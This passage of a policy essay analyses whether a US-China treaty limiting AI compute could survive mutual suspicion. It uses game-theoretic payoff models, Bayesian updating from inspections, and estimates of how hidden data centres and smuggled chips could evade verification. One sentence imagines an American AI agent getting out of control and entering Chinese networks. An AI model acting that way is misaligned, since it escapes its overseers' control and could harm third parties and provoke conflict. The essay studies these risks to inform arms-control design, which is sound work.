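Chinese officials have less need to suspect a secret American plan, because the United States openly restricts their access to chips. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Before the presidents' next planned meeting, in Miami in mid-December, the ministry accused Washington of double standards for criticising new Chinese regulations after years of imposing its own export controls and sanctions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

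Chinese actors could easily conclude from this that the United States would use an AI treaty to freeze its lead. A cap on computing power that both sides observed would leave the United States with more chips and better models than China. Dodge and Hochberg fear the reverse, that a cap would help China catch up, but this would mostly happen if China cheated or kept improving in ways the cap did not cover. Verification would not remove the Chinese worry, because it applies even to a treaty that both sides observe, but a higher cap for China or access to more chips might.

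American statements give Chinese leaders good reason to think that Washington wants to keep its lead in AI. Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead", and Dodge and Hochberg want to deny AI capability to China as broadly as possible. A Chinese official could conclude from these statements, without any intelligence reports, that some Americans think limits on AI should apply only to other countries.

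Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Before the first talks, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the two governments discuss chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere.

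These public statements are poor evidence of what China's leaders believe in private. The American record is far more open, as it is for the Soviet germ-weapons decision.

### Talks about accidents, not limits

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The two governments held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

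The channel could prevent one kind of false alarm without limiting what either country builds. If an American AI agent got out of control and entered a Chinese computer network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

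Calls to go further were growing in the United States. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should coordinate and governments should cooperate to slow development of the most advanced AI. That month Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

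At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi told him that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this. After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

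Bessent expected the next session to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. The governments scheduled it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Neither government has publicly proposed to the other a limit on computing power.

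### Motive or justification

Dodge and Hochberg probably believe their claims about Chinese cheating, but fear of cheating does not seem to be their only reason for opposing a treaty. They name no inspection or concession that would satisfy them, and they put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They also treat China's support for regulation as a sign that it plans to cheat, and would be unlikely to see Chinese opposition as a sign of good faith. Their main aim is for the United States to keep its lead over China, which would give them reason to reject a cap even if both countries complied with it.

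Trump's stated reasons for refusing limits are American leadership and money, not Chinese cheating. His conduct does not suggest great alarm about a secret Chinese project either. He put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and said China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. He may simply be confident, since he also says the United States is leading "by a lot". Suspicion seems a more likely motive for the November chip rule, which targeted the foreign data centres that Chinese companies had been using. But a government that only wanted to protect its lead might have written the same rule.

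China's complaints about American restrictions are also both sincere and useful, because they support its case for a self-sufficient chip industry, which it wanted before the restrictions began. The United States recently licensed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, which provides a partial test of whether easing the restrictions changes China's plans. Udinmwen reports Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply. If that is right, the easing did not change China's plans. But Bessent has an interest in saying so, and a Chinese company might avoid the H200 because it fears that Washington will cut off the supply again.

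## How suspicion weakens penalties in an agreement on AI compute

An agreement on AI compute would have to deter cheating by governments that already distrust each other. The obvious threat is that if one cheats, the treaty will end and its rival will race in earnest. That threat would do little to deter a government that thinks its rival is already racing, and perhaps nothing to deter one that expects to win before anyone can respond.

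### A prize that puts the winner out of reach

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state could reassure others that it will not misuse powerful AI, says that "some have even claimed" AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, or lasting dominance over all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that AI would at some point let the leader keep or widen its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

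If they are right, deterrence has a problem that it did not have with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the comparison with a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the attacker's loss from the attack itself, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. The prize must be worth at least about 122 to justify an attack that is 90 per cent likely to succeed, and at least 9,100 if the chance is only 10 per cent. Submarines and hardened silos keep π low, so both sides can risk waiting.

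The paper argues that the loser of an AI race has no such second strike, because the first state to build a general AI that obeys it would dominate every field and leave the other with almost nothing. If the leader instead lost control of its AI, the other state would suffer the full disaster too. Waiting is therefore dangerous. But this conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the winner would take almost everything.

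Such an advantage would undermine a treaty because a state that cheated might be too strong to punish by the time it was caught, and a state that had complied might have no chance to recover.

### Detection and penalty in the threshold

In the basic model, the suspicion threshold is q* = g/(g + h), where g is what a state gains by complying if its rival complies, and h is what it gains by cheating if its rival cheats. The chance of detecting a violation in time to respond is d. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

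| Outcome | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| The treaty holds | 50 |
| The state cheats and wins unseen | 100 |
| The state cheats and a complying rival catches it | 20 |
| Both race openly | 40 |
| The rival cheats and wins unseen | 0 |

If the rival complies, complying is worth 50. Cheating is worth 20 with probability d and 100 otherwise, so

g = 50 − [20d + 100(1 − d)] = 80d − 50

If the rival cheats, a state that also cheats is in a race worth 40. A state that complies catches the rival with probability d and joins the race in time, which is also worth 40, but otherwise it gets nothing. So

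h = 40 − 40d = 40(1 − d)

| Detection probability | g | h | Suspicion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 | 14 | 1/8 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 12 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4 | 0.85 |

With 90 per cent detection, the treaty holds even under a great deal of suspicion. At 70 per cent it holds only under moderate suspicion, and at 65 per cent the threshold falls from a third to an eighth. Below 62.5 per cent, g is negative and the state cheats even if it trusts its rival completely.

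These figures get worse if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. If winning undetected is worth 150 instead of 100, cheating at 70 per cent detection is worth 59 on average, while complying is worth only 50. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of the rival's honesty would not help. Fear of the rival's victory can also weaken the penalties, even if winning is still worth only 100. If the rival's undetected victory is worth −100 because it would mean subjugation, complying while the rival cheats is worth −2 instead of 28, h rises from 12 to 42, and the threshold falls from a third to an eighth.

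### A dead treaty cannot punish

The penalty in this model is the fall from 50 to 20 when a complying rival catches the state cheating. It appears in g but not in h, because if the rival is cheating too, there is no working treaty to lose, and the state ends up in an open race whether or not anyone catches it.

The threat therefore shrinks as suspicion grows, even when the treaty text and the inspectors stay the same. At 70 per cent detection, a state that fully trusts its rival expects to lose 0.7 × 30 = 21 in penalties if it cheats. A state that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is cheating expects to lose 10.5, and one that is 90 per cent sure expects to lose 2.1.

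Harsher penalties help. If getting caught were worth −50 instead of 20, g would rise from 6 to 55 and the threshold from 0.33 to 0.82. But h would still be 12, so a state certain that its rival was cheating would cheat too, however harsh the penalty. A Soviet scientist who believed that America had secretly kept its germ weapons would hardly have worried about the collapse of the Biological Weapons Convention.

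### Penalties that outlast the treaty

Other countries could instead impose a penalty of 20 on any state they catch cheating, whether or not its rival is cheating too. At 70 per cent detection, a cheating state would lose 14 on average, which would raise g from 6 to 20 and lower h from 12 to −2. Complying would then be better even for a state that is certain its rival is cheating (28 against 26), so no level of suspicion would justify cheating.

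The outside penalty must exceed about 17 to work at 70 per cent detection and about 21.5 at 65 per cent, so a penalty of 20 would work at the higher rate but not the lower. If the state values the rival's unseen victory at −100, the penalty must exceed 60. A penalty of 20 would then raise the threshold from 0.13 to 0.42 but would not remove it.

An outside penalty for secret cheating may also push a suspicious state to leave openly. If withdrawal leads to an open race worth 40, a state prefers withdrawing to complying once it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above about 45 per cent. Open withdrawal is probably better than secret cheating, since the rival at least knows the state has left, but the treaty still ends. To prevent this, outsiders would have to penalise the forbidden work itself, whether or not the state was still a member.

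Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They want the halt to cover every country. A coalition would enforce it through sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects.

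The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, which could work well against a smaller state. But if one of them cheated, its rival would be the main enforcer, and if both cheated, it is hard to see who would punish either. The few other countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could withhold them, but China would have less to lose because the United States already restricts what it can buy. Outsiders might also prefer to dispute the evidence, as Roberts says some of America's partners did in earlier cases.

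Sabotage is another threat that does not depend on a treaty being in force, because a state can sabotage its rival's data centre even while cheating itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposed deterrence system called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), in which states would threaten each other's most dangerous projects with sabotage and, as a last resort, physical attack. The paper describes deterrence as promising but questions whether states should usually pursue it, because upholding the threat could mean firing missiles at a data centre and risking nuclear war. A false alarm would also do far more harm under such a system than under one that relied on sanctions.

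### Which assumptions carry the result

The invented payoffs affect the exact thresholds but not the difference between the two kinds of penalty, which depends on whether the treaty's penalty disappears when both sides cheat. If a cheating state could still expose its rival first and persuade others to impose sanctions, some of the penalty would remain and h would be smaller.

Another assumption in the model is that getting caught is worse than an open race (a payoff of 20 against 40). If the complying rival merely resumed its own programme, the cheat would get 40 when caught. With a 70 per cent chance of detection, cheating would then be worth 58 and complying 50, so the treaty would fail even without suspicion. This is Iklé's objection to measures that only restore the balance that would have existed without a treaty.

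The least realistic assumption is probably that both sides are equally likely to detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg argue that an American company would find it much harder to hide a violation than a Chinese one. Suppose that China would catch an American violation 90 per cent of the time, and the United States would catch a Chinese one only half the time. For the United States, g is then 22 and h is 20, so it would comply up to a suspicion of about 52 per cent. For China, g is −10, so it would cheat however much it trusted the Americans. An American government that accepted these figures would have good reason for suspicion above 52 per cent, and the treaty would fail on both sides. Better detection of Chinese violations would make China more likely to comply and reduce the harm to the United States if it complied while China cheated.

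### If the advantage is small or brief

A sceptic can object that AI is unlikely to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a lasting one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not gain lasting dominance. A country with better AI would still need time to turn it into weapons, factories and trained forces, and rivals could copy or steal the AI meanwhile. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

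How much a six-month lead matters depends on whether the leader improves its AI faster than rivals can copy it. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems might automate AI research and produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years. In that case, six months could be a long time. If progress depends more on building power stations and chip factories, six months is a modest head start.

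The treaty is much sturdier if an unseen win brings only a modest advantage. Suppose a side values its own unseen win at 70 instead of 100, and its rival's at 30 instead of 0. At 70 per cent detection, g is 15 and h is 3, so the threshold is 0.83, nearly as high as with 90 per cent detection and the original values.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar contrast in a model where developers imitate whichever strategies pay best. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. If others find them out, they also lose their payoff for that round. When a prize of 10,000 is 100 rounds away, it is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 from ordinary business. Losing a round's income is then a trivial penalty, and unsafe development spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78 per cent. When the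 prize is a million rounds away, it is worth 0.01 a round, and a high enough chance of being found out keeps unsafe development rare.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the advantage as a variable from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. This advantage depends partly on how hostile the two states are and how quickly a win becomes military power. The model is meant to show how self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

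The threshold, however, depends on what governments believe about the advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that foreign governments might be extremely worried about powerful AI even if the stronger claims are doubtful.

### Trust and the speed of detection

Some AI developers have stated preferences that match those of an assurance game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and model their problem. Two developers advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and each earns more the further it is ahead. Continuing risks a disaster that ends profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states such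 as the United States and China.

If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nothing left to gain from continuing. If developers are slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, the one that stops first stays behind for too long before its rival responds. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, although there are other equilibria in which both stop.

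Fudenberg and Koh then let each developer suspect that its rival is "crazy" and will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, there is an equilibrium in which both developers stop at once and another in which both race. When trust is high, two sensible developers are unlikely to race forever. In the paper's main illustration, where detection takes two periods on average, the boundaries between these levels of trust are at about a 9 and a 17 per cent chance that the rival is sensible. These figures are low because racing in this example brings disaster after one period on average, so stopping is worth the risk even if the rival is probably crazy.

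Faster detection can also do harm in this model. Although it makes stopping first safer, it also reduces what a developer loses by waiting for its rival to stop. If each developer thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is sensible, they can agree to stop together when detection takes longer than about 2.3 periods on average. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a compute agreement harder to start.

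The danger of disaster works much like a treaty penalty here. Only the leading developer's technology determines the risk, so a developer cannot reduce it by stopping while an equally advanced rival keeps racing. The danger therefore gives it a reason to join a halt that it expects to work, but not to stop alone. This would change if each additional racer added its own risk, as it might if any large project could lose control of its AI. A developer's fear of its own accident would then lower h as well.

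### When openness makes a race more dangerous

States that are racing may also react badly to learning how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that divide their effort between speed and safety. The winner deploys the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster for both. The model's "decisiveness" is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 73 per cent chance when it is 10.

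More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Openness can make a race safer or more dangerous. States tend to relax when they learn that one is far ahead, since the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope, but they may cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are level. In the main example, where losing to the rival is almost as bad as a disaster, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

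Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate the danger of secrecy. They argue that the United States raced because it thought it was behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. Their argument explains the haste of the late 1950s better than the eventual size of the American force, since the build-up continued after US intelligence corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles in September 1961.

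The model suggests that inspectors under a compute agreement should be careful about what they reveal. Chan puts Chinese AI models only several months or more behind American ones, so if the two governments knew more about each other's progress, they might conclude that either could win the prize. Inspections would be safer if they showed that each side is keeping to the limit without showing how good its AI models are. But the model does not include a treaty, and so does not include cheating, and agreements are left to later work.

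### How people play an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, and the analysis covered 338 people. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5.

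In each round, the players earned 1 each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for someone who had always played unsafe, and proportionally lower for someone who had sometimes played safe.

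These rules give the following average winnings in a race between players who never change their move.

| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the opponent does. At 60 per cent the game is an assurance game, in which unsafe play is better only if the player puts the chance that the opponent will play unsafe above about 0.32. That threshold is close to the one for the compute agreement at 70 per cent detection. At 90 per cent the threshold is about 0.97, so unsafe play makes sense only for a player who is almost certain that the opponent will play unsafe too.

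The players did not behave like that. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. Their other prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would explain their choices, also failed. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. If a player was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of playing unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but less consistently across the results.

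The finding about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and it does not establish cause, because each move depends on the whole game before it. The players also saw what their opponents had done, whereas a government under a treaty often has to guess. The players had no agreement to break, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat the threshold as a prediction, because the players seem to have responded more to what the other side had just done than to a large change in their own risk.

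Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In a statistical model of the choices, the opponent's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players carried the most weight for GPT-5-nano, as the setback risk did for two of the Gemini models.

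The language models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q changed how it played, and the size of the change depended on which letter stood for which move.

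## Whether verification can lower suspicion

Suspicion can break a compute agreement even when the penalties are harsh, so it matters whether inspections can reduce suspicion. A clean inspection should reduce it more when inspectors were more likely to find any violation that existed. They could have a high chance of finding violations at the data centres a state declares, but probably a much lower chance at any it hides.

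### What a clean year is worth

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding real cheating. Imagine 100 rivals like this one. Thirty are cheating, and inspectors catch 15 of them in the first year. The other 15 pass, along with the 70 honest ones, so 15 of the 85 with a clean record are cheats, or 18 per cent. In general, if q is the suspicion beforehand and d is the yearly chance of detection, a clean year changes suspicion to

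q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

A second clean year brings it down to 10 per cent and a third to 5 per cent.

A sceptical government might start with the same suspicion but expect inspectors to find only one violation in ten. After three clean years, its suspicion is still 24 per cent. Suppose both governments would cheat if their suspicion were above a threshold (q*) of 20 per cent. The first government then starts complying after one clean year, while the sceptic is still cheating after three, even though both have read the same reports.

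| Clean years | Suspicion if d is 50% | Suspicion if d is 10% | Suspicion if half of all cheats can never be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 24% | 18% |

The last column omits the other columns' assumption that every year brings a new chance of detection. If inspectors catch half of all cheats in the first year but their methods can't detect the rest, the first clean year lowers suspicion as much as it does under that assumption. Further clean years with the same methods don't lower it any more, though a different kind of inspection might.

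More clean reports will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that the inspectors can detect cheating, because good and bad inspectors alike report nothing when no violation has occurred. If anything, a clean record slightly favours the sceptic, since inspectors who miss violations are more likely to produce one. Finding out how good the inspectors are requires testing them on staged violations.

American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that this conclusion came almost entirely from presumption. Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence surprised no one. The presumption had some basis, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's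 son-in-law defected. But because analysts expected to find nothing even if Iraq was cheating, finding nothing could not lower their suspicion. Corona's photographs could lower suspicion in 1961 because they would probably have shown a large Soviet missile force if one had existed.

Inspectors also have to be free to report what they find. According to a 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. Suppose inspectors find half of all violations but their government discloses only one in five of these. To anyone who sees only the public record, the chance of detection is then 10 per cent, as the sceptic thought. Governments do not always hold back, and the Reagan administration announced some Soviet violations that had probably never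 happened. Still, the risk that findings will be withheld is a good reason to decide who will publish them before inspections begin.

### One alarm can undo several clean years

Inspectors can also report violations that did not take place. Suppose suspicion has fallen to 10 per cent, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm in half of the years in which a state is cheating and in 5 per cent of the years in which it is honest. Out of 1,000 such states in a given year, the 100 that are cheating set off 50 alarms and the 900 honest ones set off 45. An alarm should then raise suspicion to 50 out of 95, or 53 per cent, so nearly half of the accused states are innocent even though the false-alarm rate is only 5 per cent.

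If nobody investigates the alarm, suspicion takes four more clean years to fall back below 10 per cent. An honest state has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in ten years. If two honest states monitor each other, the chance rises to 64 per cent, so even a treaty that both sides keep is likely to have a false alarm in its first decade.

A sceptic who discounts clean reports because the inspectors are poor should also give less weight to their alarms. If inspectors find only 10 per cent of real violations and still raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time, an alarm raises suspicion from 10 per cent to just 18. Some critics dismiss every clean report yet treat any alarm as proof. That is consistent only if they believe the inspectors miss nearly everything but almost never accuse an innocent state. This could be true of a defector with documents, but it is less plausible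 for satellites and power meters.

A follow-up inspection can remove most of the added suspicion. If it would detect 90 per cent of real violations and finds nothing, suspicion falls from 53 per cent back to 10. That detection rate is demanding, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that nuclear safeguards aim for about 90 per cent when a state diverts a significant amount of material. The accused state might also refuse the inspection. If a cheat would always refuse and an honest state would refuse half the time to protect its secrets, a refusal raises suspicion from 53 to 69 per cent, which is still well short of proof.

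The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no party has ever used this right. One likely reason is that a government has to make an accusation first. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states tend not to accuse a country that has a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual readings from monitored computers should trigger an inspection automatically. Inspections would then be more common but less insulting, because no government would have to accuse anyone. The drawback is that inspectors would also be sent to many data centres that had broken no rules.

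Who does the inspecting also matters. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. But two-party treaties have rarely used neutral inspectors. In 95 per cent of cases the parties inspected each other, so the United States and China would have to break with custom to use a neutral body. A country that sends its own inspectors may still not be convinced, as happened when Soviet officers toured American sites in 1991.

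### Hidden data centres

The hardest violation to rule out is covert AI training in an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

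That million is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very cautious because it assumes that one owner has collected all the missing chips in one place. But even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. A separate search for large data centres, also using public sources, found facilities holding only about 15 per cent of the chips.

Whether a search can find a data centre depends heavily on the centre's size. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centres of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The last two columns give rough estimates of how long each data centre would take to train a model with 10^24 or 10^27 operations, the lowest and highest limits in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The estimates are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful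 operations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
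| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 800 years |

A ban on runs above 10^27 operations looks fairly easy to police. Breaking it within a year would take a data centre with about 80,000 chips, which is hard to hide. A limit of 10^24, as in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much harder to police, because a building with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month and satellites would probably miss the building.

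Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites become unreliable for detecting data centres below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate relies on one analyst's image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners try to conceal their data centres, hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

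Searching for smaller sites also produces more false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If 20,000 exceeded 0.1 megawatts and a search wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to check. Cryptocurrency mines would add more, because they draw the same steady load as AI chips.

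### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so there may be no single suspicious building to find. But the chips come from very few places. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

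Inspectors could start with existing methods. They would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips could report their own location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

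Tracking helps most with chips that have not been made yet. For chips already sold, it depends on old records and honest declarations. Epoch AI, a research group, added up public allegations of chips being diverted or going missing on their way to China, and the total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That equals about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI is still almost certain that the true amount smuggled is higher, because journalists and officials do not find every case.

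A stock this size would be enough for three of the largest data centres in the table. A government that failed to find hidden chips when the treaty began would remain unsure whether its rival had any, and clean reports from the declared sites would do little to reduce that doubt. But chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a hidden stock loses some of its value if inspectors can keep new chips from reaching it.

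### Watching the data centres that states declare

Verification is more promising for known data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared models came from the declared work, that the models have the properties their owners claim, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

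Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence for these tasks. Security features inside the chips can record what the chips do. Network taps can copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors can measure things like power use, so that inspectors can compare both with the owner's declaration. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that the layers would fail largely independently of each other.

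Verification layers are more useful when they are independent. If six independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. They would also help with the problem in the last column of the first table, because a cheat who got past the sensors could still be reported by his staff.

But each layer is limited by the weakest of its four tasks. Taps and sensors cannot monitor a data centre where nobody has installed them. If a hidden site escaped all three technical layers, the chance of catching it would fall from 88 to 66 per cent. The remaining layers depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed largely hidden from the West for years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

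At a declared site, inspectors could use compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips do, inspectors check it, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 5 per cent would still be enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the strictest limit. They would need to account for more than 99 per cent to rule out a forbidden run under that limit. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, they would hardly need the register, because the whole data centre could not do that much work in a year.

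Inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work by checking only a random sample of it. They would rerun each sampled piece of declared work to see whether they get the same result. If all of about 400 reruns match the declared results, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the register is false. This assumes that a check never passes false work, and engineers have yet to show that checks are this reliable against a determined government.

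Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and human inspectors need no new technology, and some chips already have basic versions of the security features. But the taps, sensors and software to analyse their data still need development, and Baker and colleagues say it will probably be possible to get around the technical layers until that work is much further along. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they cover need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them.

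Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their plan would need special monitoring hardware in every covered data centre and at least one secure data centre that both sides trusted. Their conclusion is encouraging only if governments pay for the work. A treaty signed before this work is done would have to rely mainly on in-person inspections of data centres.

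### Access that reassures can also expose secrets

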